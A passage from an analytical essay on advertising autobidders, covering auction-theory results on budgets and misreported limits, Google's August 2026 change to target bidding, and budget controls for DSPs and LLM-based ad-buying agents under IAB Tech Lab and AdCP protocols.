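Feng and colleagues also measure the result by liquid welfare, the most that advertisers would pay for what they won. They calculate it from the advertisers' true preferences and hard budgets, not their declared limits, so an advertiser cannot make the market look more efficient just by declaring a larger budget.

In any pure equilibrium, where every advertiser settles on definite instructions, liquid welfare is at least half of the best possible. An example shows that this guarantee cannot be improved. One advertiser values the whole supply at $100 but can spend only $1, and another values it at $1 and has no hard budget. The best division gives the first advertiser 1 percent, worth $1, its entire budget, and the second 99 percent, worth 99 cents, for a total of $1.99. But in one equilibrium the first advertiser buys everything for $1, so liquid welfare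 is only $1. As the first advertiser's valuation grows, the ratio of liquid welfare in this equilibrium to the best possible approaches one half.

When no pure equilibrium exists, there is a mixed one, in which some advertisers choose at random among several instructions. The guarantee then falls to an average of at least a quarter of the best possible liquid welfare. It still holds if advertisers don't know one another's preferences but know how likely each set of preferences is.

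The guarantees still hold if the platform removes maximum bids and lets advertisers set only budgets. If advertisers can set only maximum bids, the losses can grow in proportion to the number of advertisers. Suppose 100 small advertisers each value the supply at $10,000 but can spend at most 50 cents. Two larger advertisers value it at $2, can spend $1 each, and are almost always in the market. The best division gives each small advertiser 1 percent, and liquid welfare is $50. But if advertisers cannot set budgets, a small one that bids above 50 cents risks winning the whole supply on the rare day when both larger ones are absent, and then it could not pay. In the equilibrium that Feng and colleagues construct, the small advertisers therefore bid 50 cents, the larger ones bid $1 and win nearly every time, and liquid welfare is about $2.

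A budget caps an advertiser's total spending, which protects it from an unexpectedly large bill and lets it bid more boldly. A limit on average cost per click lacks this benefit. In this model it has the same effect as a maximum bid, since all the clicks an autobidder buys cost the same. Advertisers thus have a reason of their own to keep using budgets, even if competition changes the amounts.

The guarantees don't measure how far limits have moved. In the example with two equal advertisers, the supply is worth $100 however they divide it. Liquid welfare is as high as possible whether the budgets are $1 or $25.

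### When it pays to misreport a limit

Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth (2024), in *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World*, ask when a value-maximizing advertiser with a fixed budget or target CPA gains by reporting a false one. An auction passes their test only if an advertiser can never gain by misreporting its budget or target, whichever equilibrium the autobidders reach. Second-price auctions fail for both.

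Their example has two advertisers, A and B, and four ads with these values:

| | Ad 1 | Ad 2 | Ad 3 | Ad 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to A | 2.1 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Value to B | 1 | 20 | 25 | 100 |

A's true budget is $20 and B's is $49. If both report truthfully, one equilibrium has A bidding 70 cents per unit of value and B bidding 91 cents. A wins ads 1 and 2 for $19.11, and B wins ads 3 and 4 for $35. If A instead reports a budget of $10, A's autobidder bids $1 per unit of value and B's bids about 22 cents. A wins ads 1, 2 and 3 for $10. B can no longer keep ad 3 because, at A's new bids, ads 3 and 4 would together cost $50, which is $1 more than B's budget. By halving its reported budget, A increases the value it wins from 42.1 to 72.1.

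A could also have won those three ads after reporting $20, since the autobidders might have reached a different equilibrium. The lower report helps by ruling out the bad equilibrium. Liaw and Zhu object that a fair test should compare the worst outcomes of truthful and false reports, or the best outcomes of each. They find that, by either comparison, second-price auctions give advertisers no reason to report a target CPA below the true one. If each autobidder has to bid a single multiple of value, they prove this only for two advertisers. Their result does not cover budgets. In the example above, A's false report improves even its worst outcome.

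First-price auctions also fail Alimohammadi and colleagues' test if autobidders bid optimally, but they pass if each autobidder must bid the same multiple of its value for every ad. Alimohammadi and colleagues warn, however, that advertisers might get around this suboptimal rule by splitting a campaign into several with different limits. *Vulnerabilities of Single-Round Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* (Li and Tang, 2022) also finds that an advertiser in a second-price auction can win more by demanding a higher return, because one changed bid can set off adjustments across the market. It finds that first-price auctions with single-multiple bidding generally avoid this problem.

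Advertisers gain less from misreporting when they compete hard for every ad. Alimohammadi and colleagues give conditions under which each of two advertisers does best by reporting truthfully. These conditions require the advertisers to place similar relative values on the ads. In the table, B values ad 4 five times as much as A does, and A values ad 2 twice as much as B does. Differences like these let A shift B's spending from one ad to another by changing its own limit.

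These gains come from reporting a tighter limit, so they are not evidence that competition loosens limits. The models also take each advertiser's true limit as fixed. Reporting a looser limit risks making the software spend more than the true limit allows, so Liaw and Zhu exclude such reports. In Feng and colleagues' model, an advertiser may have no fixed limit below its hard budget. It chooses the best budget for itself given what its rivals do, so the budget it chooses can rise.

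### Loosening the instructions of a learning agent

Advertisers can gain by loosening their instructions when their agents learn by trial and error. In *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021), each user tells a software agent what an item is worth, and the agents then bid against each other repeatedly. The agents minimize regret, so over time each does about as well as the best single bid would have done in hindsight.

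Suppose an item is worth 0.4 to one user and 0.5 to a rival in a second-price auction. If both report their values truthfully to their bidding agents, the first user always loses. If the first user claims a value of 1, its agent wins almost every time at an average price of about 0.27, so the user gains about 0.13 per auction. The losing agent earns nothing whatever it bids, so its bids spread across the whole range up to 0.5 instead of settling at its true value, and this keeps the average price well below 0.5. In a first-price auction, the common learning methods that Kolumbus and Nisan analyse lead the winner to pay about what the item is worth to the loser, and users gain nothing by misreporting.

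A companion paper, *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021), shows how loosened instructions can leave everyone worse off. In its example, scaled up here to whole numbers, two firms use agents to decide how much to produce. Each firm tells its agent what a unit costs to make. The true cost is $60 per unit, and the market price is $120 minus $1 for every unit the two firms produce in total.

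| Cost reported by each firm | Units made by each firm | Price | Profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both report $60 (true) | 20 and 20 | $80 | $400 and $400 |
| One reports $45, the other $60 | 30 and 15 | $75 | $450 and $225 |
| Both report $48 | 24 and 24 | $72 | $288 and $288 |

A firm that understates its cost makes its agent produce too much. This would hurt the firm if the rival's output stayed the same, but the rival's agent responds by cutting output, which more than makes up for the loss. The rival has the same incentive, so both reported costs settle at $48, and each firm earns 28 percent less than if both had told the truth. The false reports cause this loss, since each agent does what is best given the cost its firm reported.

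A firm can also drive out a rival by loosening its agent's instructions. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that, in some markets of this kind, the firm with lower costs can understate its costs to its agent so much that its competitor stops producing. Market selection then favours the firm with the more aggressive instructions, even though both agents follow their instructions equally well.

Competition among principals doesn't always end in a harmful race. In one of the paper's examples, both users misreport and both end up better off than if they had told the truth. In a class of games where the two users have opposed interests, each has a reason to misreport, but once both do, their payoffs return to what they were under truthful reports. Whether competition does harm depends on how one agent's actions affect the other's.

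### From models to live markets

These results show what advertisers would have reason to do, not what they actually do. Feng and colleagues' main model assumes that advertisers know one another's preferences and can predict where the autobidders will settle. A small business that checks its account once a month is unlikely to calculate a best reply to its rivals' budgets, though it might reach a similar budget by adding money whenever its sales fall. Kolumbus and Nisan cite studies of large ad-auction datasets in which bids were consistent with regret minimization. Those findings concern how bidders adjust bids under a given set of instructions, so they don't show how often advertisers change the instructions.

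Measuring escalation would require a record of each advertiser's budgets and targets over time and a way to separate the effects of rivalry from those of demand. A toy shop and its competitors may all double their budgets in December because more people are buying toys. A stronger test would follow advertisers after a new competitor entered their market while demand stayed steady, and compare their budgets and targets with those of similar advertisers who faced no new competitor.

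Figures on overspending would not show this effect. A campaign that spends $1 a day in January and $25 a day in December shows no overspending if the advertiser raised the budget to match. For premise 4, this means that an obedient agent does not guarantee a stable limit. The limit holds only if the principal has a good enough reason to keep it while rivals raise theirs, or if someone else can stop the principal from raising it.

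## Google's August 2026 change to target bidding

The company that runs an autobidder can also change how the software uses a limit without the advertiser touching it. Google did this on 17 August 2026 for campaigns that had a target CPA or target ROAS but too small a daily budget to buy everything the target allowed. Google's help page *Changes to target based bid strategies* gives the example of a campaign with a target CPA of $10 that has been getting conversions for $5. Unless the advertiser lowers the target, the campaign's conversions will now cost closer to $10.

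If the campaign spends its full budget of $100 a day, it goes from 20 conversions a day to 10. The software still obeys the same two limits, since spending stays at $100 and the average cost stays within $10.

The change covered Search, Shopping and Travel campaigns, as well as Performance Max and Demand Gen campaigns, which place ads across several of Google's channels. Hotel and Display campaigns already worked this way, while App campaigns and two kinds of video campaign kept the old behaviour. Campaigns with ample budgets and those with a single budget for a whole period were also exempt, according to Google's *Frequently asked questions about changes to Target-based bid strategies*. Google finished the worldwide rollout on 27 August, according to a notice quoted in *Google's August 17 Target-Based Bidding Update Finished August 27* (Schwartz, 2026).

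### Why campaigns used to beat their targets

The earlier bid rule explains how a campaign could pay half its target. With a slack target, the rule reduces to

bid = v / a_B,

where v is the expected number of conversions and a_B the budget's shadow price. The tighter the budget, the higher a_B and the lower the bid.

Suppose a campaign can buy 10 conversions a day at $4, 30 at $6 and 60 at $16. With a budget of $100, a value maximizer buys all the $4 conversions and 10 of the $6 ones, for 20 conversions at an average of $5. Another dollar would buy a sixth of a conversion, so a_B is 1/6 and the software bids $6 per expected conversion, well below the target.

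Without a budget, it would buy all the $4 and $6 conversions for $220, which leaves $180 of room under the target. Each $16 conversion uses $6 of that room, so it could buy 30 of them. It would bid $16 and end the day with 70 conversions for $700, an average of $10.

A binding budget makes the software bid less than the target alone would, though not always less than the target itself.

Google has described the old behaviour in similar terms. According to a Google sales slide reported by PPC Land, the system lowered the bids of budget-limited campaigns to stretch their budgets, which made conversions cheaper. Google presented this as a problem because low bids kept campaigns out of auctions for valuable customers. But lowering bids this way is the best strategy for a value maximizer with $100 to spend.

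Google's help pages describe the new results but don't give a formula. An autobidder would produce these results if it set its bid from the target alone and used the budget only to limit how many auctions the campaign enters. In the example, it would bid $16 and spend its $100 in a seventh of the day, winning 10 conversions at an average of $10. It could also spread the same purchases over the day by skipping most auctions.

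If this is right, the target in budget-limited campaigns used to be only a limit and is now a level to reach. This is an inference, but other descriptions support it. In a June post for software developers, Google (2026) wrote that campaigns with a target would focus on achieving it rather than on maximizing volume. Vallaeys, who runs the ad-management software company Optmyzr, says in *Google Is Making Smart Bidding More Obedient* that the change affects which instruction takes priority when budget and efficiency conflict.

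On this reading, the autobidder no longer fits the standard model of a value maximizer, because it buys 10 conversions when its limits would allow 20. It also doesn't stop when it has enough, because it targets a cost per conversion and still spends the whole budget.

### Google's case for the change

Google's main argument is that the old behaviour made results unpredictable when an advertiser changed its budget, as the same example shows. The right-hand column assumes that the autobidder now bids as if the target were its only constraint.

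| Daily budget | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 20 conversions at $5.00 | 10 conversions at $10 |
| $220 | 40 conversions at $5.50 | 22 conversions at $10 |
| $460 | 55 conversions at $8.36 | 46 conversions at $10 |
| $700 | 70 conversions at $10.00 | 70 conversions at $10 |

Before the change, an advertiser that raised its budget from $220 to $460 paid $16 for each extra conversion, and its average cost rose by more than half. Now every extra $10 buys one more conversion. The advertiser can plan more easily, but at every budget below $700 it gets fewer conversions than before. Costs have become predictable because advertisers with small budgets now pay the average price that only those with large budgets used to pay.

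Google also argues that the change makes its products consistent. Ginny Marvin, who represents Google's ad products to advertisers, said that campaigns with ample budgets already behaved this way, in an exchange reported in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Making Broader Smart Bidding Updates?* (2026). The example supports her claim, since a value maximizer with no budget limit keeps buying until its average cost per conversion reaches $10. But it does so because the extra conversions add to the value it maximizes, whereas a campaign limited to $100 gains nothing by paying more for each conversion.

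Google says the change will not directly increase advertisers' spending and that it will always respect their daily and monthly budgets. That is correct for a campaign that already spent its whole budget. Google's total revenue could still rise, because the campaign now wins fewer ads for the same $100 and Google can sell the rest to someone else. The advertiser might also raise the campaign's budget to win back the lost sales.

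Advertisers had nine weeks' notice. Google announced the change on 15 June (PPC Land, 2026) and sent notification emails in early July. On 6 July it released a tool that shows a campaign's past performance and lets the advertiser set that performance as the new target. The tool doesn't suggest a target for campaigns with fewer than seven conversions, because their results are too erratic.

Resetting the target works in the example. With a target of $5, the ten $4 conversions leave $10 of room, enough to buy ten at $6, so the campaign again gets 20 conversions for $100. But the new target suits only the prices at the time the advertiser set it. If every price halved, the old software would have adjusted by itself and bought about 37 conversions with $100, while a campaign with a $5 target would still buy 20 until the advertiser lowered the target again.

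For advertisers who want the most from a fixed budget, Google recommends Maximize conversions, a setting with no target. In the example, it would also buy 20 conversions for $100. But if every price tripled, it would keep spending $100 a day at $12 per conversion, while a campaign with a $10 limit would buy nothing. The old arrangement found the cheapest conversions when the budget was short and also protected the advertiser when prices rose. Maximize conversions finds the cheapest conversions but doesn't protect against price rises. A target does protect against them, but the advertiser has to revise it regularly to get the cheapest conversions.

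### The conflict of interest

The most direct criticism comes from Poulain's *Google's Bidding Change Proves Agentic Advertising Has An Agency Problem*, which objects that advertisers treat the bidding software as their own impartial employee. Google runs the marketplace, the software and the measurement of results, and it earns more when advertisers spend more. Poulain argues that a target is now a price the advertiser has agreed to pay, not a ceiling that the platform will try to beat. Poulain accepts that Google was open about the change and that the software is doing what Google designed it to do.

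Poulain is an executive at Goodway Group, an agency that buys ads for clients, and the article recommends the kind of human oversight that agencies sell. Mike Ryan, another prominent critic, works for Smarter Ecommerce (smec), which sells ad software and agency services. He said Google had explained the change badly and its sales staff had used it to push for larger budgets. But he told advertisers not to panic and said the change was not inherently a way to increase budgets.

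Some objections come from how advertisers had been using targets. Search Engine Journal says Google was solving a real problem, but that some advertisers had deliberately set loose targets to stay efficient within a fixed budget. They meant a $10 target as a safety limit they hoped never to reach, but Google's software now treats it as the result they want.

Court findings give stronger evidence that Google's interests can diverge from those of advertisers. A US court found in August 2024 that Google had used monopoly power to charge more for search text ads than a competitive market would allow. Search Engine Journal's *Google's Search Antitrust Ruling* describes trial evidence that Google had internal "pricing knobs" that raised the winner's price without any change in bids or ad quality. One, in use from 2019, multiplied the runner-up's score, and Google projected it would raise prices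 for top positions by 5 to 6 percent. Advertisers could not opt out. A law firm seeking advertisers as clients sponsored the article, but the article cites the court's opinion and trial exhibits by page and number, so readers can check its claims.

Google made those changes to the auction and the August change to the bidder. A company that runs both can raise what an advertiser pays by changing either one. The August change was public, although a Google vice president had testified that the company tended not to tell advertisers about pricing changes.

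### Results after the rollout

Early data suggest that the change had the effect Google predicted, but sooner than expected. Rijo (2026), in *Budget-limited campaigns lost their 20% ROAS surplus in 3 weeks, smec finds*, reports on smec's analysis of campaigns it has access to. The median budget-limited campaign had been beating its target ROAS by about 20 percent, but within three weeks it was roughly matching the target. Each dollar of advertising therefore brought in about a sixth less sales value, a much smaller loss than the halving in Google's example.

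*Data On Google Ads August 17 Bidding Update* (Schwartz, 2026) reproduces Ryan's charts of earlier smec figures, which compare campaigns with and without a budget limit. The cost per click rose for budget-limited campaigns and diverged from the cost for the others. Ryan concluded that many cheap clicks had become available to campaigns with ample budgets. The charts also indicate that budget-limited campaigns had been missing auctions mainly because they bid too low, and that this pattern was reversing. This fits the explanation that the software now bids higher until the budget runs out.

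The comparison helps rule out a seasonal rise in prices, which should affect both groups. But if the change made cheap clicks available to the other campaigns, their costs would fall, and the gap between the groups would overstate the rise in costs for budget-limited campaigns. The data also come from one firm's clients, mainly retailers.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported no obvious jump in prices. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google's 10-Q Says CPCs Rose 4%*, Alphabet's average cost per click in search rose 4 percent in the third quarter of 2026 compared with a year earlier, the same increase as over the first nine months of the year. That average covers every kind of campaign, and the change was fully in place for only the last five weeks of the quarter, so even a large effect on budget-limited campaigns might not show up in it.

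A report by the agency Grey Matter found a much bigger increase, about 21 percent for the same keywords at 14 of its clients. However, according to Search Engine Journal's *Same B2B Google Ads Keywords Cost About 21% More, Agency Data Shows*, the report compares April to September 2026 with the same months of 2025. Most of the 2026 period came before the change.

Some advertisers seem to have reacted by tightening their limits. According to Rijo's description of the smec podcast, the hosts said that some competitors raised their target ROAS even though the change didn't affect their campaigns. A higher target ROAS makes an autobidder bid less, so the hosts thought these advertisers were giving up clicks unnecessarily. The observation is second-hand, but it is a real example of advertisers changing their limits in response to market events, in a direction that lowers bids rather than escalating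 them.

### What a platform can do with a limit

Google can easily enforce limits on the autobidders because it runs them. It places the bids, records the spending and sends the bill, so it can stop a campaign at its budget even when more conversions are available. It can also correct a fault in every autobidder it runs without waiting for each advertiser to install an update. The August change reached campaigns worldwide in ten days.

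The same control lets the platform redefine a limit without changing the number in the advertiser's settings. An auditor who compared spending with the budget, and average cost with the target, would find nothing wrong after 17 August. Such checks are one reason for firms to prefer constrained agents, but they show only whether an agent stayed within its limits. The loss in Google's example came from the agent performing worse within those limits, which is much harder for an advertiser to detect.

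The change also exposes a gap in Mehta and Perlroth's explanation of why firms choose targets. In their model, a target protects the advertiser if reserve prices later rise, but the model assumes that the autobidder stays the same. An advertiser that submits a target as a safety limit has no such protection if the platform can decide to deliver at exactly that cost.

This weakens the evidence for premise 4. Google replaced the old version of the software for all the affected campaigns at once, whereas in ordinary market selection advertisers would compare the two versions and the better one would spread. The new version's wide use is therefore little evidence that it serves advertisers better than the alternatives. A platform has good reason to offer bounded agents, since few firms would hand their money to software with no limits, but its reasons for deciding what those limits mean may differ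 from the advertiser's.

### Whether rival platforms restrain Google

An advertiser that dislikes the new behaviour can reset its target, use bidding software that Google doesn't own, or move its spending to another platform. Suppose a rival platform sells conversions at $8. The advertiser has no reason to move while Google delivers them at $5. It does if Google's cost rises to $10, because $100 would then buy 12.5 conversions from the rival and only 10 from Google. But Google could raise the cost to $7.50 without driving the advertiser away. Competition therefore limits how much a platform can take, and the limit depends on the price of the next best option.

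*Platform Competition in the Autobidding World* (Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues, 2024) studies how this kind of pressure affects the choice between first-price and second-price auctions. All four authors work at Google. In the main model, two platforms each choose an auction format, and two advertisers then decide what target to give each platform's autobidder. Each advertiser wants as many conversions as possible while keeping its average cost per conversion across both platforms below a fixed limit. An advertiser does best when the last conversion it buys costs the same on both platforms.

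A single platform would earn the most revenue from first-price auctions if autobidders bid the same multiple of value for every ad. With two platforms, a second-price auction can earn more, because advertisers respond to high costs on one platform by lowering their targets there. When both formats give each ad to the right advertiser, the better format depends on a measure of how strongly advertisers change their bids in response to a new format, multiplied by a measure of how similar their values for the ads are. Whatever the other platform does, second-price auctions earn more if this product is above 1, and first-price auctions earn more if it is below 1.

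The paper also warns platforms against judging a change too early. If a platform switches to first-price auctions, the autobidders adjust quickly while the advertisers' targets stay the same, so revenue at first holds steady or rises. Advertisers then notice they are getting less, lower their targets on that platform and raise them elsewhere. Revenue may end up lower than before the switch. The same could happen after August 2026, so a rise in Google's revenue in the first few weeks would not show that the change had increased revenue in the long run.

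The model only indirectly supports the idea that competition between platforms protects advertisers when a platform redefines their limit. Its platforms choose an auction format, but their autobidders always treat a target the same way. Its advertisers have a cost limit but no budget, whereas the August change affected only campaigns short of budget. Aggarwal and colleagues describe the case with budgets as an open question. The advertisers in the model also know one another's values and can predict how every autobidder will behave.

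Real advertisers know much less, and some have few alternatives. In its 2024 ruling, the court found that Google had monopoly power in search text ads, but not in the broader market for search advertising, which includes ads sold by retailers such as Amazon. It also found that many advertisers did not realize Google was responsible for price changes. Such an advertiser might blame rising costs on a rival or its own website, and not move its spending elsewhere.

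Some advertisers do move spending away from Google. A marketer in North Carolina cut one client's spending on Google search from $2,000 a month to $500 over about a year and moved the money to Bing, Reddit and other services. The marketer complained that AI-written answers were pushing ads down the page, a change that anyone could see by running a search.

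## Ad-buying agents that the auctioneer does not own

Google could change how its autobidders treat a target because it runs both the auction and the bidding software. On much of the web, separate firms do these jobs. A publisher, such as a news site, offers its ad space through a supply-side platform, and an ad exchange holds the auction. Demand-side platforms, or DSPs, bid on behalf of advertisers, and one DSP can buy through many exchanges.

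*PlatformBid* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the exchange requests bids and each DSP bids according to its client's goal and limits. The advertiser gives its budget and target CPA to the DSP, not to the exchange. An exchange that receives a $4 bid therefore can't tell whether the campaign behind it has $5 left or $50,000.

Aggarwal and colleagues note that either the platform or a third party can own an autobidder, and they describe the bidding problem the same way in both cases. But the surrounding arrangements differ.

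| | Bidder run by the auctioneer | Bidder run by an independent DSP |
|---|---|---|
| Who can enter | Advertisers that the platform accepts | DSPs that the exchange accepts, with their clients |
| Who enforces the budget | The platform | The DSP |
| Who sees the records | The platform sees limits, bids and sales | The DSP sees its clients' limits and bids; the exchange sees all the bids but not the limits |
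| Who gains from higher spending | The platform | The DSP, the exchange and the publisher |

Some firms fall between the two columns. Google, for example, has run an exchange as well as a DSP called Display & Video 360.

### How a DSP keeps to a budget

Google says advertisers using Display & Video 360 can set budgets both for a group of purchases and for each item within it. Microsoft's *Key budgeting and pacing concepts* warns that a campaign with no budget at any level may keep running indefinitely, even if other safeguards are in place.

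A campaign can exceed a budget that software enforces if spending records arrive late. Broadsign's *Budgeting and Pacing*, a guide to buying ads on digital billboards, gives the example of a campaign that spends $10 a minute with records that lag by five minutes, which can go $50 over budget before the software stops it. The possible overshoot is the spending rate times the delay, so an agent that can spend faster needs more up-to-date records. An auctioneer that runs the bidder can avoid much of this delay because it records the sales itself. These guides explain how the controls work but not how often campaigns overspend, so they can't show whether DSPs keep to budgets as reliably as platforms do.

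DSPs usually charge a percentage of what their clients spend. O'Kelley, whose company Scope3 promotes AI agents as a cheaper alternative, estimates that each intermediary between advertiser and publisher takes 5 to 15 percent, and that together they take about half the advertiser's money. If four firms each took 15 percent of the money that reached them, the publisher would get about 52 percent, so intermediaries would take half only if their fees were near the top of that range or the chain of firms was long.

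A percentage fee gives a DSP a reason to want larger budgets, but no reason to waste a fixed budget. Suppose an advertiser has a budget of $100 and its DSP charges 10 percent. The DSP earns $10 whether the remaining $90 buys 10 conversions or 20. If the advertiser's cost target limits spending instead of the budget, the DSP earns more by spending until the average cost reaches the target. The DSP has no ad space of its own to resell, so it lacks one of the incentives behind the conflict over Google's August change.

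Yang and colleagues, several of whom work at the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, build the platform's interest into the bidding problem by adding limits set by the platform to the advertiser's budget and cost limit. One possible limit keeps total revenue from falling below what an existing bidding method would have earned. Software that bought every advertiser the same conversions for 10 percent less, and left the savings unspent, would violate this limit. Research on demand-side platforms (DSPs) omits such a limit because a DSP's task is to serve the advertiser.

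An advertiser can also replace its DSP and keep buying the same ad space. This makes the DSP market a better test of premise 4 than Google's replacement of one version of its software with another, because clients can compare rival bidders in the same auctions if they have reliable figures. Eric Schmitt, an analyst at the research firm Gartner (2026), argued that better economics for an advertising platform need not lower advertisers' costs, and that marketing chiefs need independent evidence of their returns. A DSP can't provide independent evidence about its own bidding, even though it is independent of the seller.

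### Agents that do more than bid

Since late 2025, the ad industry has been developing ad-buying agents based on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Calling several agents hosted outside the auction can take longer than the auction, according to IAB UK's *Is the future agentic?*. One solution is to run an outside developer's agent on the host platform's computers. PPC Land's *IAB Tech Lab opens Agentic RTB Framework for container-based advertising* reports that the host keeps control of the data and that each agent must declare what it intends to do. The host can therefore restrict an agent it doesn't own.

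Other agents make the slower decisions around the auction, which advertisers using an ordinary autobidder make for themselves. IAB Tech Lab, a standards body for digital advertising, publishes a buyer agent that companies can adapt. According to its *Buyer Guide Overview*, the advertiser submits a brief with its objectives, budget, dates and audience. The agent then divides the budget among channels such as television and mobile, finds sellers, compares their offers, negotiates prices and books the deals. The Ad Context Protocol (AdCP), a rival standard, also covers making the ads.

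IAB Tech Lab's agent can make some of those spending choices without a person's approval. It normally waits for a person to approve deals before booking them, although a setting intended for testing removes this step. Once the campaign is running, the software compares spending with the plan and proposes transfers between channels. It can apply these transfers automatically because their approval step is off by default, according to IAB Tech Lab's *Budget Pacing & Reallocation*.

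The guide's example is a campaign with $150,000 to spend from July to September. By mid-August it should have spent about $74,000, including about $22,000 on display ads and about $37,000 on internet-connected television. It has instead spent $28,000 on display and $30,000 on television. Under the guide's rule, the software would propose moving just under $6,000 from television to display.

The calculation uses only the speed of spending, not whether display ads produced more sales, so a channel that wasted money quickly could receive more of it. The campaign's total budget stays the same, and no single proposal can move more than 30 percent of it ($45,000 in this case), though a series of proposals could move more. The software can also pause a campaign when its spending strays more than 25 percent from the plan.

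### Negotiated and invented prices

An agent that negotiates needs a limit on price as well as a budget. IAB Tech Lab's *Negotiation* gives an example in which the buyer's agent opens at $20 per thousand impressions, will pay at most $30 and raises its offer by $2 a round. The seller asks for $32, the agent offers $22, the seller comes down to $28 and the agent accepts. The agent would have walked away if the seller had stopped lowering its price or the talks had gone past five rounds.

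Fixed rules in the code make these decisions, so a seller can't persuade the language model to exceed the ceiling as long as the agent negotiates this way. But under these rules the agent accepts any price at or below $30. It takes $28 even though the seller has just come down by $4 and the agent's next offer would have been only $24. A seller that learned the ceiling could ask for $30 immediately and get it. The marginal bid in Mehta and Perlroth's model has the same weakness.

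A negotiating agent also faces a risk that an ordinary auction bidder doesn't. Rival bids help set the price in an auction, but a negotiating agent needs an estimate of a reasonable price. PPC Land's *AAMP 2.3 blocks AI agents from inventing ad prices* reports that earlier versions of IAB Tech Lab's agents could make up a price per thousand impressions when real data was missing. Suppose a seller asks $28 for space that normally costs $12. An agent that had invented a usual price of $35 would treat the offer as a bargain, and a $30 price ceiling would not prevent the purchase.

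IAB Tech Lab addressed this in version 2.3 of its Agentic Advertising Management Protocols, released on 30 July 2026, according to PPC Land's *AI agents buy like TV buyers*. The update adds a field that records the source of each price throughout a negotiation, so a company can trace prices and stop the agent from inventing a minimum price. TV Technology's *IAB Tech Lab Upgrades Open Framework for Agentic Advertising* lists further safeguards, including checks on the server whenever a price can change and human approval for spending outside set thresholds. Every step that commits money must also follow fixed procedures, so that the same inputs always lead to the same result.

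The new field can expose an invented price, but not a seller's inflated quote, which would have a genuine source. PPC Land's account is based on a note in which IAB Tech Lab says its agents have passed nearly 5,000 unit tests. Unit tests check small pieces of code one at a time, so they provide little evidence of how the agents would perform against sellers trying to exploit them.

The update also lets a company restrict which vendors the agent deals with. The software filters out unapproved vendors before the agent considers them, and checks again just before completing a transaction. This protection is off by default. An autobidder confined to one platform needs it less, because the platform has already decided who may sell there.

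### Keeping a total across many sellers

A price ceiling doesn't limit total spending. Suppose an agent has a budget of $100,000 and orders $40,000 of advertising from each of three sellers. Each order is within the budget, but together they cost $120,000. A DSP can prevent this because all its purchases pass through its own system. When an agent deals directly with sellers, no seller can see how much the agent has spent in total.

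AdCP deals with this by keeping the authorized budget in a separate program, called a governance agent. The buying agent requests approval from it before looking for ads, and the seller must make its own check before carrying out a purchase. In the example, the governance agent could refuse the third order because the first two had already used $80,000. It can also approve an order with conditions or, according to AdCP's description, send the order to a person for review. The seller receives a code identifying the approved action but doesn't normally see the advertiser's full budget.

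Like Broadsign's budgets, this arrangement depends on purchases being recorded promptly. The governance agent updates the remaining budget when it receives a report of a completed purchase. If two orders reached it before either purchase was reported, it could approve both and exceed the budget, unless it set the money aside when it approved the first. The overspend could then be as large as an entire order, rather than the amount spent in a few minutes of bidding.

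Budget checks of this kind also require sellers to cooperate. They are experimental in AdCP 3.0 and apply only to sellers that declare support for them. The code carries a digital signature, but AdCP lets sellers decide whether to verify it. A seller that refuses an order over the buyer's limit loses a sale, so it has little reason to check carefully unless it expects the advertiser not to pay for unauthorized orders.

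Some sellers and their suppliers add their own controls. CMOtech reports that PubMatic, which helps publishers sell ads, checks transactions on its system regardless of which buying agent starts them, and that buyers can add budget thresholds and approval rules. Publishers using software from Prebid, an industry group that develops open-source advertising tools, can hold an order until a person approves it, according to Prebid's *create_media_buy*. These controls can't stop an agent from overspending elsewhere.

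AdCP's budget checks let an advertiser raise its own limit by registering a new version of the plan with a larger budget, which the governance agent then applies. Every change requires a new version number, so the plans could provide the budget history needed to measure whether competition makes advertisers raise their budgets. Researchers would need permission to see that history, since the totals stay with the buyer by default. Advertisers can add restrictions to the rules in AdCP's shared registry, such as those on advertising alcohol, but can't remove any.

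So far these protocols provide more evidence about how to design limits than about how bounded agents fare in competition. PPC Land's *How IAB Tech Lab plans to prevent agentic AI's fragmentation problem* reports that PubMatic launched its system for AI agents in January 2026 with live campaigns on internet-connected TV. But EMARKETER, in *Agentic Media Buying*, expects widespread adoption to take years, whichever of two competing standards buyers choose.

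A spending cap can therefore work even if the auctioneer doesn't own the bidder. Some party has to keep an up-to-date total of the agent's spending and be able to refuse the next purchase, even when the agent's objective favours it. A DSP can do this for everything it buys, and a governance agent can do it across sellers that consult it. But a total can't show whether an agent has paid an invented price, bought from an unsuitable seller or moved money to a channel that wastes it, so an agent able to do these things can spend its whole budget badly without exceeding the cap.

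## Averaging over small bids, and the Knight Capital loss

A target CPA limits the average cost of a conversion, so an autobidder that pays $14 for one conversion can still meet a $10 target by paying $6 for the next. An agent that exceeds a spending cap cannot undo the breach with later purchases. An average limit suits advertising because a campaign buys thousands of cheap ads, so each mistake is small and many later purchases can offset it.

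Luck also matters less as purchases accumulate. Suppose an autobidder pays 50 cents per ad and each ad has a 5 percent chance of producing a conversion, for an expected cost of $10 per conversion. If it buys 8,000 ads, it will get 400 conversions on average, give or take about 20, or 5 percent. (This range is one standard deviation either way, which covers about two thirds of cases.) The average cost per conversion will therefore probably fall between $9.50 and $10.50. If it buys only 80 ads, it will get 4 conversions on average, give or take about 2, or 50 percent, and the average cost could easily be anywhere from $6.67 to $20.

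The variation is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of conversions, if the conversions are independent. They aren't independent if something like a broken checkout page would stop all 400 conversions at once. Averaging also can't remove an error that is always in the same direction. If the true chance is 4 percent whenever the software predicts 5 percent, each conversion costs $12.50 on average, however many ads the campaign buys.

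### How the budget controller works

The budget method that Balseiro and Gur published in *Learning in Repeated Auctions with Budgets* corrects itself after every auction. In its basic form it serves a profit maximizer with a budget B to spend over m auctions, which allows an average of B/m per auction. Gaitonde, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Budget Pacing in Repeated Auctions*, restate it in steps. Leaving out an upper limit that they place on the shadow price, the steps are:

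1. Start with a budget shadow price, a_B, of zero.
2. In each auction, bid v / (1 + a_B), where v is the ad's value in dollars. If the remaining budget is smaller than that, bid the remaining budget.
3. Record the payment, which is zero if the bid loses.
4. Change a_B to max(a_B − step × (B/m − payment), 0) and go to the next auction.

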